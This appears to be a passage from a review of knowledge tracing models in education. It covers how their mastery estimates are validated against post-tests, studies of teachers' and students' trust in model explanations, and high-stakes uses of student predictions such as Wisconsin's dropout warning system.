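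To measure the problem, they scored each change in the prediction for the concept just practised as +1 if it went the right way (up after a right answer, down after a wrong one) and −1 if it went the wrong way. The average is m1, and a companion measure, m2, also counts the size of the change. For the swings, w1 is the average change in all predictions from one answer to the next, and w2 is a version that gives large jumps more weight. The remedy adds penalties to the network's training error:

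new error = old error + λ₁·r + λ₂·w1 + λ₃·w2²

r is the network's error in reproducing the answer the student has just given, and each λ sets the strength of one penalty. The table converts m1 into the share of estimates that moved in the right direction, ignoring any that did not move.

| Dataset | AUC for the next answer, before and after | Estimates moving the right way, before and after | Average change per step, before and after |
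|---|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments 2009–10 | 0.821, 0.823 | 65%, 72% | 0.083, 0.023 |
| ASSISTments 2015 | 0.737, 0.737 | 81%, 91% | 0.028, 0.012 |
| ASSISTments 2017 | 0.734, 0.729 | 56%, 65% | 0.069, 0.015 |
| Statics 2011 | 0.816, 0.835 | 37%, 74% | 0.136, 0.007 |
| Simulated students | 0.826, 0.826 | 42%, 95% | 0.043, 0.020 |

The two networks predicted the simulated students' next answers equally well, but one moved its mastery estimate in the wrong direction more than half the time, while the other almost never did. AUC cannot distinguish the two networks, even though a teacher looking at their charts would draw opposite conclusions about the same student.

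The regularised estimates look more sensible, but they may now follow the marks too closely. On the simulated data, the AUC for the answer just given rose from 0.864 to 0.999, so almost every student who answered correctly ranked above almost every student who answered wrongly. A good estimate would rank some students who slipped above some who guessed correctly. With the parameters of the earlier Bayesian example, a student at 0.95 who slips falls to 0.75, while a student at 0.05 who guesses correctly rises only to 0.31. The simulated students guessed correctly a quarter of the time, so such cases must have been common.

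Simulated students also have abilities that the researchers assigned, so Yeung and Yeung could have compared the estimates with those abilities, but their measures use only the marks. They acknowledge that nobody can say how small the swings should be, and a network that never changed any estimate would have a perfect w1 of zero. *Survey of Loss Augmented Knowledge Tracing* (2025) describes the penalty as allowing changes that the student's answers support, but its printed formula penalises every change. Whether the answers outweigh the penalty depends on λ.

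Ha, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Trustworthy Knowledge Tracing*, found the same fault in the key-value network. In their example, the predicted chance of success on a question falls from 0.90 to 0.34 after the student answers that question correctly. Their remedy penalises any prediction that falls after a right answer, including predictions for unrelated questions. It changed AUC by less than 0.005. The penalty also makes it harder for the network to represent a student who forgets one topic while practising another.

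### How often other students get the question right

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Fully Understand Students' Knowledge States?*, measured how accurately a model can predict students' answers from the questions alone. Most questions in the standard datasets have many more right answers than wrong ones, or the reverse. Always predicting the more common result for each question, which gives every student the same predictions, was correct 67% to 69% of the time on three datasets, with an AUC of 0.68 to 0.70.

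Cui and colleagues then rebuilt the test sets so that each question had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Deep knowledge tracing, the key-value network and attentive knowledge tracing all did much worse, with average AUC falling by about 9% on two ASSISTments datasets and 16% on EdNet. They conclude that the models succeed largely by memorising whether right or wrong answers are more common for each question.

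A lower score on the balanced test doesn't prove that a model's mastery estimates are wrong. Suppose every student has mastered a question's concept, but one in ten slips and answers incorrectly. A model that estimated their mastery correctly would predict success each time and be right in 90% of cases. In a balanced test set, half the answers would be slips that no model could predict, so the same model would be right only half the time. The simple rule's 67% to 69% is stronger evidence, because it shows how much of a good score can be reached without estimating what students know.

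Cui and colleagues' remedy is to train an extra part of the network on the question alone and subtract its contribution from the final prediction. Comparing students who answered the same question removes the effect of difficulty more directly. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2023) do this in *Counterfactual Monotonic Knowledge Tracing for Assessing Students' Dynamic Mastery of Knowledge Concepts*, with a measure called GAUCM (group AUC of mastery). For each question, GAUCM is the probability that a student who answered correctly has a higher mastery estimate for the question's concept than a student who answered incorrectly. If two students with estimates of 0.8 and 0.6 got a question right, and two with 0.7 and 0.3 got it wrong, three of the four pairs are in the correct order, so the score is 0.75. The final score averages over questions, giving more weight to those with more answers. The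 measure works only where each question requires a single concept.

| Model | AUC, 2012–13 data | GAUCM, 2012–13 data | AUC, 2017 data | GAUCM, 2017 data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value network | 0.736 | 0.543 | 0.720 | 0.575 |
| Learning process-consistent model | 0.780 | 0.586 | 0.776 | 0.609 |
| Item response ranking | 0.727 | 0.629 | 0.698 | 0.638 |
| Counterfactual monotonic model | 0.788 | 0.695 | 0.779 | 0.713 |

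The key-value network's mastery readout, which EKT adapted, is only slightly better than chance at ranking students on the same question. Item response ranking, which assumes that a student's knowledge never changes, predicts answers less well, but its mastery estimates rank students clearly better. A school that chose between these two products by AUC would therefore get the worse mastery estimates.

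### Whether a sensible curve is a true one

Zhang, Qian and colleagues train their own model under the rule that a student's estimated mastery of the concepts in a question should be at least as high after a right answer as after a wrong one. To enforce this during training, the program reverses the mark after each answer and recalculates the estimates. In their example, a student's estimated mastery of a decimals concept is 0.70 after a right answer and would have been 0.51 after a wrong one.

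The published formula penalises even estimates that obey this rule. The penalty is proportional to (1 − d)², where d is the estimate after a right answer minus the estimate after a wrong one. With estimates of 0.70 and 0.51, d is 0.19 and (1 − d)² is 0.66. The penalty reaches zero only if a right answer puts the estimate at 1 and a wrong answer puts it at 0. Training therefore favours estimates that react strongly to a single answer, while Yeung and Yeung's smoothing discourages such reactions. Each group considers its own curves more reasonable.

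The GAUCM results may also favour this design. The formula does not specify whether to use the mastery estimate from before or after the student answered the question. If it uses the later estimate, a model can score well by raising mastery for everyone who answered correctly. When Zhang, Qian and colleagues added the same penalty to the key-value network, its GAUCM on the 2012–13 data rose only from 0.543 to 0.558, so most of the new model's advantage must come from other parts of its design.

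A program that set mastery to 1 after every right answer and 0 after every wrong one would satisfy the rule perfectly and be useless. Estimates can also rise sensibly for a student who doesn't understand the material. Suppose she believes that longer decimals are always larger. She will correctly put 0.45 above 0.3 and 0.375 above 0.2, and her estimate for ordering decimals will rise after each answer. She will get 0.5 and 0.125 wrong, but if the software hasn't asked her about such a pair, no rule about the shape of the curve can reveal the problem. These rules can expose suspect estimates, such as one that regularly falls after right answers, but they can't establish that the remaining estimates are true.

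### Comparing estimates with a separate test

A test that students take outside the software provides stronger evidence. For *Extending Deep Knowledge Tracing*, Scruggs, Baker and McLaren used records from 598 sixth-graders at five schools in the northeastern United States. Over six days, the students worked through 36 or 48 problems on decimals and then took a 43-item post-test covering four skills. The models received 70,552 first attempts but no post-test results.

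Scruggs and colleagues compared deep knowledge tracing (with Yeung and Yeung's remedy), the key-value network, Bayesian knowledge tracing and performance factors analysis, which is a logistic regression on a student's past successes and failures. They took the final skill estimates from the last two models, which produce them directly. For all four models, they also averaged the predicted probability of success over every item the student had attempted on a skill. The table gives the correlations between these estimates and post-test scores.

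| Estimate | Ordering decimals (22 items) | Number line (6 items) | Sequences (4 items) | Addition (11 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep knowledge tracing, averaged | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Key-value network, averaged | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Performance factors, averaged | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| Performance factors, final value | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, averaged | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
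| Bayesian knowledge tracing, final value | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

How the estimate was read from the model mattered more than which model was used. On ordering decimals, averaging raised the correlation for performance factors analysis from 0.28 to 0.69, close to that of the neural networks, without changing the regression. Part of the reason is that on three of the four skills nearly all the final values had drifted towards 0 or 1, while few students got everything right or everything wrong on the test. This doesn't fully explain the gain, because averaging also helped on ordering decimals, where no final value was above 0.95 or below 0.05.

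A correlation of 0.72 is respectable and means that the estimates account for about half the variation in test scores. The low figures for sequences may be due more to the test than to the models, since a score based on four items depends a lot on luck. The average is also a poor guide to progress, because a student whose predicted chances rose from 0.2 to 1.0 could have the same average as one whose chances fell from 1.0 to 0.2.

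Three years later, Baker, Scruggs and colleagues repeated the comparison with more models in *How Well do Contemporary Knowledge Tracing Algorithms Predict the Knowledge Carried out…*, which covered 16 kinds of estimate from ten algorithms. They used 68,033 first attempts by 500 middle-school students who played a game about decimals for seven days and then took a 37-item post-test, in which 31 items covered the game's five skills.

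One of the 16 estimates needs no model, because it is just the share of questions on a skill that the student got right at the first attempt. The table shows the published results for this baseline and seven other estimates, averaged over the five skills. The error is the root mean square difference between the estimate and the test score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Estimate | Average rank correlation with the test | Average error |
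|---|---|---|
| Logistic knowledge tracing, averaged | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Elo with an overall ability, averaged | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Key-value network, averaged | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Performance factors, final value | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, averaged | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Share right at the first attempt | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Deep knowledge tracing, averaged | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Bayesian knowledge tracing, final value | 0.37 | 0.36 |

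The simple share had a higher average rank correlation than 8 of the other 15 estimates, including deep knowledge tracing and the final value from Bayesian knowledge tracing. Many of the gaps are tiny, and Baker and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance because the data violated the assumptions of the usual tests. Still, a vendor's estimates add little if they cannot beat a percentage that a teacher could calculate in a spreadsheet.

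Logistic knowledge tracing, a regression that accounts for each item's difficulty and each student's overall level, did best. One of its developers is also an author of the study. Elo, adapted from chess ratings, treats each answer as a match between the student and the question, and the version in the table includes one overall ability per student. Both methods pool information across skills, as does the key-value network. Pooling helped most on addition, where the average student had fewer than four attempts at the calculations themselves. The three pooled estimates had correlations of 0.50 to 0.53 there, compared with 0.28 for the simple share.

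Here too, an estimate may partly reflect general ability. If a student's work on sequences improves the estimate of her addition, that estimate may rank students well on the addition test without showing whether addition is her weak point. The published correlations in both studies compare each estimate only with its own part of the post-test, so they don't show whether the addition estimate predicts addition better than it predicts sequences.

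The errors are a reason for caution about cut-offs. Performance factors analysis ranked students well, but nearly all its final values were above 0.99 or below 0.01, so they were meaningless as test scores. Even the best estimates had an average error of about 0.32. On the 2020 post-test, the standard deviations were between 0.23 and 0.31, which is the error from predicting the class average for every student. If scores in the game study had a similar spread, the estimates predicted an individual's score no better than the class average would. Rescaling the estimates to match the difficulty of the test would help, but until then a raw value of 0.95 has no fixed meaning.

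Mao, Lin and Chi found a different ranking of models in *Deep Learning vs. Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2018). They predicted post-test scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, for 169 students using a physics tutor and 475 using a probability tutor. For the Bayesian model, they put the final mastery estimates for 7 or 10 concepts into a linear regression. They trained a long short-term memory network to output the score directly. The Bayesian version had smaller errors, at 0.147 against 0.183 in physics and 0.162 against 0.179 in probability.

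This does not contradict the decimals studies. Mao and colleagues fitted both models to post-test scores, which corrects estimates that are too high or too low. They gave both models response speeds as well as marks. Also, 169 students are very few for training a network.

Pre-test scores correlated with post-test scores at 0.76 in physics and 0.67 in probability. Students who start ahead usually finish ahead, so an estimate can predict post-test scores well without detecting anything students learned in between. The network was best at predicting whether students had gained from the tutor. The model that best predicts post-test scores may therefore not be the one that best detects learning.

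*Module 4*, a teaching module on deep knowledge tracing, notes that researchers rarely if ever compare deep models' own skill estimates with post-tests, partly because most large datasets do not include any. It also mentions unpublished work in which the key-value network's internal concept estimates predicted a post-test less well than averaged predictions did. Simulated students are an easier alternative because the researcher sets their mastery. *Investigating Knowledge Tracing Models using Simulated Students* (2021) uses them to study how well models estimate mastery from a few answers and decide when a student can stop practising. But simulated students learn, slip and guess only in the ways the program specifies, so a model that shares the program's assumptions has an unfair advantage.

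### A validation study for one product

A school or group of schools could find out whether a particular product's mastery estimates reflect its students. Suppose the product reports mastery of eight concepts, including fractions and slopes, and stops assigning practice on a concept once the estimate reaches 0.95. About 600 students would take a short test at the start of term and a longer one later, on a day chosen at random for each student, so that they are tested at different stages of practice. If they had all finished practicing, their estimates would be close together at the top of the scale, and even good estimates would correlate weakly with test scores.

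Teachers who cannot see the estimates would write and mark the tests, using new questions and giving no hints. Testing all eight concepts with ten questions each would make a very long paper, so each student could take three concepts chosen at random, which gives about 225 students per concept. The schools would save the product's estimates just before the test and set the pass marks for the study before anyone compares the estimates with the test results.

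The estimates should predict the test scores better than the start-of-term test and the share of first attempts that were correct, whether those two measures are used together or separately. If they don't, the schools can use the simpler measures instead.

To find out whether the product separates the concepts, the researchers would take the students who took both tests and subtract each student's slopes estimate from her fractions estimate, and her slopes score from her fractions score. They would then check whether the two differences are correlated across students. If the product tracks only general ability, the differences will be almost unrelated, even if each estimate correlates well with the score for its own concept. A product that fails this check might still identify students who are struggling overall, but teachers should not use it to choose which concept a student practises.

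The researchers would also need to check the cut-off by counting how many students with an estimate of 0.95 or more for a concept reach the pass mark on it. With 200 such students and a pass rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. For a group of 50, such as students still learning the language of instruction, it is about 11 points, so the study would need to recruit more students from any group for which the schools want a precise pass rate. It should also report the pass rate separately for students with only a few answers on the concept, because their estimates depend most on what the model has learned from other students. A retrained model can give the same student a different estimate, so the vendor would have to repeat this check after each major update.

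## What teachers do with the explanations

A valid mastery estimate with a faithful explanation helps a student only if someone makes a better decision because of it. Researchers have rarely tested this. When Khalid and colleagues published their experiment in November 2025, they knew of no earlier user study that compared knowledge tracing models by interpretability.

### Choosing tasks for simulated students

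Khalid and colleagues first had a program teach simulated students. Each student had to learn two skills from four tasks. Two tasks trained one skill each, and the other two, one easy and one hard, trained both. The students learned from every attempt, twice as much from a success as from a failure on the same task, and never forgot. After each attempt, the program used a knowledge tracing model to pick the task with the largest expected gain, and it stopped once the model indicated mastery. It taught 1,000 students with each of three models: Bayesian knowledge tracing, performance factors analysis and deep knowledge tracing.

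With either of the two readable models, students reached mastery after a median of 6 tasks, which is about the best possible. With deep knowledge tracing, the median was 14, and in most runs the program never stopped on its own, so the researchers cut it off at 30 tasks.

Part of this gap may come from how the program used the deep model. Deep knowledge tracing gives no ability estimate, so the program had to add up the expected changes in its four predictions instead. The simulation shows that a program can easily act on readable estimates, but people may use them differently.

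Khalid and colleagues then gave the same choices to 12 people who taught at a university research institute and had at least six months' experience. The students were camels learning to travel in space, so that the teachers wouldn't rely on knowledge of a real subject. Each teacher taught nine students, three with each model, without knowing which model was in use. The screen always showed the student's past results and the predicted chance of success on each task. With the readable models, it also showed a graph of the student's estimated ability in both skills.

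| | Bayesian knowledge tracing | Performance factors analysis | Deep knowledge tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median tasks to mastery, program choosing | 6 | 6 | 14 |
| Median tasks to mastery, teachers choosing | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Stopped before mastery, program choosing | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Stopped before mastery, teachers choosing | 16% | 5% | 3% |
| Usability rating, out of 100 | about 60 | about 60 | about 50 |

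With the opaque model, deep knowledge tracing, the teachers did far better than the program did, but with the readable models they did slightly worse than it. They still preferred the readable models. On a questionnaire about trust in automated systems, they rated their understanding of the Bayesian model 0.84 standard deviations higher than their understanding of deep knowledge tracing. They also rated performance factors analysis higher than deep knowledge tracing on both of the questionnaire's scales, by 0.43 and 0.81 standard deviations.

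Students reached mastery slightly sooner with deep knowledge tracing than with the Bayesian model, and the paper reports the difference as significant (p ≈ 0.047). But the test was one-sided, in the direction opposite to the original hypothesis, and a two-sided test would give p ≈ 0.09. Each model also had only 36 runs, so the early-stop percentages correspond to about six, two and one runs.

Khalid and colleagues suggest three reasons why the graphs did not help. The graphs may have overloaded the teachers, although the teachers found those screens easier to use. Teachers may also have trusted the graphs too much. The Bayesian graph tended to be too optimistic, which is consistent with teachers stopping early but doesn't explain which tasks they chose. Finally, teachers may have misread the graphs. They more often chose tasks that trained a single skill when using the readable models, and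 more often chose the hard task that trained both skills, which was the best choice, when using the deep model. When a graph shows a separate line for each skill, teachers may focus on whichever skill has the lower line.

The experiment used simulated students and an invented subject, and its 12 teachers were too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The teachers could only choose tasks and decide when to stop, whereas in a classroom they would know much more about each student. In *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, advisers acted on warning signs that the risk algorithm did not have, such as a missed appointment. The experiment also changed both the model and the graph between conditions, so an over-optimistic estimate could have cancelled out the benefit of the graph. Showing the same model's predictions with and without a graph would separate the two effects.

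### Which explanations educators prefer

Swamy, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting the Explainers*, asked university educators to choose between explanations. They trained networks to predict who would pass each of nine courses, using 110 measures of students' online activity. They grouped the courses into five pairs, each chosen for a contrast such as the language of instruction, the ratio of quizzes to videos, or whether the course was fully online or "flipped", with students watching lectures before class. LIME and SHAP identified different behaviours as important, as in the earlier comparison of explainers.

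The researchers interviewed 26 educators and used the first five interviews as pilots. Each of the remaining 21 saw three unnamed explanations for both courses in a pair. Two came from LIME and SHAP. The third was deliberately wrong, with some signs of success presented as signs of failure. These are the numbers of educators who trusted each explanation most, worked out from the published percentages:

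| Course | SHAP | LIME | Deliberately wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, flipped | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geomatics | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| Total | 17 | 13 | 12 |

The educators chose the wrong explanation 12 times out of 42 (29%); random choice would give 33%. Only three of the 21 educators preferred the same method for both courses.

There is only weak evidence for Swamy and colleagues' view that the educators trusted whichever explanation confirmed what they already believed. Before seeing any explanations, the educators named the behaviours they expected to matter most, and these matched their preferred explanation in only 26% of cases. The charts may also have been hard to judge. A long bar could show that time spent on videos was important for passing, but not whether more or less time was better, and educators found this difficult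 to understand.

Even so, 18 of the 21 could suggest at least one change to a course. Those who compared the flipped and online courses mostly proposed reordering the material or spreading the problems more evenly. A few wanted quizzes inside the videos, reminders, or more contact between students. In the other group, the explanations linked failure to how long students took to answer quiz questions correctly near the end of the course. Several educators inferred that the late quizzes became hard too abruptly and proposed easier review questions first. Others suggested shorter videos.

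These are reasonable ideas, but experienced teachers might have had them without any explanation, or after seeing only the wrong one. The study had no comparison group to check this, and nobody tried the changes in a course.

### Why more trust can mean worse decisions

Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 students, and a teacher accepts 70% of its recommendations whether they are right or wrong. She accepts 56 right ones and 14 wrong ones. Two different explanations could change this:

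| | Right recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 70 |
| Explanation A | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 90 |
| Explanation B | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 78 |

With explanation A, the teacher accepts more recommendations than with B and probably gives higher trust ratings, but also accepts three times as many wrong recommendations. Trust is therefore a good outcome only if it rises when the model is right and falls when the model is wrong. To measure this, researchers need cases with known answers, including some that the model gets wrong.

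Many studies go no further than measuring teachers' trust. *The Impact of Explainable AI on Teachers’ Trust and Acceptance* found that among 41 chemistry teachers, those who better understood a system's recommendations also tended to trust and accept them more. The teachers also understood explanations based on the subject better than explanations based on data. These findings can help in designing the screens teachers use, but accepting more recommendations is an improvement only if the recommendations are good.

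People may not rely most on the sources they say they trust most. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), eight students compared experts' answers with an AI system's. They trusted the experts more but relied more on the AI, partly because they feared being judged when they asked a person for help.

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured reliance on right and wrong advice separately. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 people without tutor training to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. GPT-4, a language model from 2023, suggested an answer and was right in 16 of every 20 cases. Participants saw the suggestion alone, with a written reason, with the relevant words highlighted, or with both. They also judged 20 cases without help. The table gives the results for the trained tutors.

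| What the tutors saw | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was right | Agreed with GPT-4 when it was wrong | Correct overall | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 75% | 52% | 70% | 6.7 |
| Suggestion only | 79% | 66% | 70% | 5.9 |
| With highlighting | 80% | 65% | 71% | 11.1 |
| With a written reason | 84% | 75% | 73% | 10.3 |
| With both | 84% | 72% | 73% | 11.9 |

Adding a written reason to GPT-4's suggestion raised agreement by 5 percentage points when the suggestion was right and by 9 points when it was wrong. Across all participants, written reasons significantly increased agreement in both cases, but explanations had no significant effect on accuracy. Participants took nearly twice as long with a written reason as with the suggestion alone. Highlighting also took extra time, without clearly changing how much participants relied on the model.

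The tutors' small gain with written reasons depended on GPT-4 being right most of the time. At 80% accuracy, the reasons add an average of 0.8 × 5 = 4 points from the cases GPT-4 gets right and subtract 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 points from the cases it gets wrong, for a net gain of 2.2 points. If the tutors responded the same way to a less accurate model, the gain would disappear at about 64% accuracy, and below that the reasons would do harm.

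People without tutor training agreed with GPT-4 more often than the tutors did, and so did better overall, at 75% against 71%. GPT-4 alone scored 80%. Chen and colleagues had made sure the first five suggestions were right so that participants would not lose confidence, which may have made them rely more on the later ones.

### When the machine's answer is wrong

Megalokonomou, Goulas and Sotirakopoulos ran a randomised experiment with about 1,300 teachers in Greece to test whether teachers correct a wrong grade. According to Monash University's *AI blind spot*, all the teachers saw a deliberately wrong grade, which some were told came from AI and others from a fellow teacher. PsyPost reports that the grade was 5 out of 10, for work that deserved 8 or 2. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the correct one.

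The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when a suggested grade was too harsh, the gap between the teachers' grade and the right grade was 22% larger if the suggestion was labelled as coming from AI rather than a colleague. For example, if the right grade was 8 and teachers raised a colleague's 5 to an average of 7, they would raise the AI's 5 to an average of about 6.8. The effect on one grade may therefore be small, but a consistently harsh tool could repeat it for many students. The experiment varied only the label, so it doesn't show whether an explanation would have helped teachers notice the mistake.

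The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. Teachers who can accept recommendations with one click but have to fill in a form to reject them will probably reject too few.

Laboratory studies may exaggerate how much people over-rely on automated advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found overreliance and four that did not. All four used experts working on tasks that fitted their jobs, while many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the outcome. But the Greek teachers were experts doing a familiar job, so expertise does not eliminate overreliance.

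Whether people see a model's explanation before or after forming their own judgment may also matter. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that people deferred more to a model if they saw its explanation before making their own medical diagnosis. Student software could ask teachers to enter their own estimate before it shows the model's, though this would take time and needs testing in schools.

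### Judging a student's mastery

In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on a decision closer to a teacher's daily work. They asked 21 trainee teachers in China to estimate how well students had mastered particular mathematics concepts, and randomly assigned them to three groups of seven. One group had no tool, one had statistics such as question difficulty and class averages, and one had those statistics plus explanations of a neural model's mastery estimates.

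The explanations let the trainees switch an answer between right and wrong and see how the estimate changed. In one example, a student who got only the first of three questions right had an estimate of 40%. The estimate fell to 34% if the student got only the second question right instead. Trainees who disagreed with the model could also enter their own estimate and see which answers a student at that level would probably give.

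| Group | Average reduction in error, on a scale from 0 to 1 | Gain in reflection, on a 7-point scale | Gain in awareness of what assessment is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Statistics | 0.033 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Statistics and explanations | 0.063 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Only the group with explanations made significantly smaller errors after using the tool than before (p = 0.009). This is encouraging, but it does not show that the explanations caused the improvement, because the difference in improvement between this group and the group without a tool was far from significant (p = 0.46). With seven people in each group, the study could have detected only a large effect. On the self-report questionnaires, explanations did significantly better than statistics alone only on awareness of assessment.

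How the study measured error is a bigger concern. Wei and colleagues had no independent test of the students' knowledge, so they used estimates from the same kind of neural model, fitted to about 25 answers per concept. Trainees whose estimates moved closer to the model's would seem more accurate even where the model was wrong. One trainee had put a student's mastery at 30%, saw that the model would predict only wrong answers at that level, and began to doubt the 30% figure. The trainee may have been making a sensible correction or simply deferring to the model, and a written test for the students would help to tell which.

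### Students who see their own estimates

Students also make decisions with these displays when the software lets them choose what to practise. Borchers, Ooge and colleagues (2024), in *How Learner Control and Explainable Learning Analytics on Skill Mastery*, interviewed six middle-school students who tried a mock-up of an algebra app. The app used bars to show mastery of each skill, as estimated by Bayesian knowledge tracing. Some versions also previewed how the bars would change if the next problem went as badly as possible, as well as possible, or as usual.

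The students tended to choose their weakest skills when they had only the bars, but were drawn to skills they had almost mastered when they had the previews. Four of the six often chose skills to keep a bar from falling, and one expected never to select a skill again if the preview predicted a drop.

This caution comes from misunderstanding what the bar measures. As in the Bayesian example worked by hand, a falling estimate means that there is new evidence against the earlier estimate, not that the student has lost the skill. A student who avoids the problem keeps a high bar that may be wrong. The app could explain this beside the preview. Borchers and colleagues did not measure learning, so it is unknown which display leads to better practice.

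*iLLuMinaTE* (2024) gave students written explanations of performance predictions and asked what they would do the following week. They most often chose to study more regularly or attempt more problems. The study then simulated the effect of the chosen actions by applying them to recorded behaviour. Average performance in the simulation rose by between 13.5% and 20.7%, depending on the explanation method.

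The strongest result in favour of explanations comes from Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They studied a program that teaches university students an algorithm and gives hints on how to use its tools. The program has up to six pages explaining why a student received a hint and how the software chose it. The researchers recruited students who scored low on conscientiousness and on enjoyment of hard thinking, because such students rarely open these pages. For one group, the first page appeared automatically with each hint. The other group had to click a button to see it, and only 7 of its 16 members did.

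When the page appeared automatically, students looked at explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. Between the first test and the last, their scores also rose by 70% of the possible improvement, versus 20% for the others. A student who started at 40 out of 100 would have reached 82 instead of 52. The effect size was 2.88 standard deviations, more than twice what Bahel and colleagues count as very large.

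An effect of that size in 36 students needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The explanations may also not account for all of it. The version with automatic pages displayed the hints in a different size and colour to make them more noticeable, so students may have learned more because they read the hints. A fair test would make the hints equally noticeable in both groups.

Bahel and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Conati and colleagues (2021), which compared hints with and without explanations in the same program. Students low in conscientiousness learned more with explanations, while highly conscientious students learned less. A school that looked only at the average could wrongly conclude that explanations make no difference.

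## Student predictions in high-stakes school decisions

When tutoring software uses a mastery estimate to choose the next exercise, a mistake does little harm because the student's next answers soon correct it. Suppose a student's estimate for fractions has just reached 0.95 in the Bayesian model worked by hand earlier. If she slips on the next exercise, the estimate falls to 0.75, the software gives her more fractions, and two right answers put her back above 0.95. But if the school uses that afternoon's lower estimate to decide who enters the advanced class, she loses her place, and her later answers can't reverse the decision.

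A cut-off that works for practice may also be wrong for placement. Suppose an advanced class requires eight concepts and a student has an estimate of 0.95 on each. Even if the estimates are exactly right and mastery of each concept is independent of the others, the chance she has mastered all eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. A 0.95 cut-off that rarely ends practice too early on a single concept would therefore admit about one in three such students who have not mastered at least one of the concepts.

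An estimate first used for low-stakes decisions can come to be used for high-stakes ones without anyone planning it. A teacher might use it to form groups because the software already stores one for every student. The school might then use it for placement because no other measure covers everyone, and eventually the district might use it to compare schools. Something similar happened with a risk score sold by Infinite Campus, a company whose software keeps student records. Education Week (2024) reports that schools in several states use the score to find students who would benefit from special attention, while Nevada uses it to distribute state aid. The score can change every day, but Nevada takes its count on 1 October.

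The best-documented cases of high-stakes use involve simpler models than neural knowledge tracing.

| Case | Type of model | What went in | What people used it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin, 2012–2023 | Combinations of decision-tree models | Over 40 facts about students and their schools, including race, family income and test scores | Deciding which students to help first |
| Nevada, since 2023–24 | Machine learning, with secret weights | About 75 facts, including grades, absences, discipline and home language | Deciding which students bring their district extra money |
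| England, summer 2020 | A statistical formula | Each school's past grades, its students' earlier results, and teachers' grades and rankings | Awarding final exam grades |

The problems with cut-offs, data and follow-up in these cases also apply to neural models, because they arise with any model that gives each student a number. The error rates can't be assumed to apply. These systems used named inputs, which are much easier to explain than a neural network's hidden state, so if an explanation could not have exposed a fault in them, it is unlikely to expose the same fault in a neural network.

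### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

At the start of each school year, Wisconsin's education department predicted how likely each student in grades 5 to 8 was to finish high school on time. Its Dropout Early Warning System then labelled the student low, moderate or high risk, and school staff could look up the results online. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders with whether they finished on time, and reported an AUC of 0.80.

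| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time | Per 1,000 students: graduated | Per 1,000 students: did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 11% | about 70% | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk | 6% | 83% | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk | 83% | 97% | 805 | 25 |

The last two columns are calculated from the rounded percentages. Students in the high-risk group were about ten times as likely as those in the low-risk group to fail to graduate on time, so Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the system sorted students accurately. Yet 77 of the 110 students with a high-risk label graduated on time, and about half of those who did not graduate on time had a lower-risk label. The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) describes an investigation that concluded the algorithms did not work. The figures are consistent with both conclusions, because the high-risk label was useful for deciding whom to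 look at first but usually wrong as a forecast that a student would not graduate on time.

The predicted probabilities were much less accurate than the ranking. Among White students given about a 35% chance of graduating on time, about 80% did so. Non-White students who graduated at the same rate had been given about a 60% chance. The system underestimated both groups' chances, but it underestimated White students' chances more. Both predictions were low enough for a high-risk label, but a counsellor working down the list would have reached the White students before non-White students who were just as likely to drop out. Perdomo and colleagues found similar gaps for students with disabilities and for those who qualified for free or reduced-price school lunches.

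The system also calculated a margin of error for each prediction, about 3 percentage points for nearly everyone, but the actual error for the White students at 35% was 45 points.

An attribution would have shown that race was an input, which some students did not know. One student wrote in The Markup of being shocked that an algorithm used race to predict students' futures. However, the attribution would not have revealed the error in the probabilities. It can show how much each input contributed to a 35% prediction, but the records of many earlier students are needed to show that the prediction should have been 80%.

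Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the labels helped by comparing students just above and just below the cut-off for a high-risk label. These students were nearly alike, so a difference in their graduation rates should reflect the label and whatever schools did in response. The high-risk label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all.

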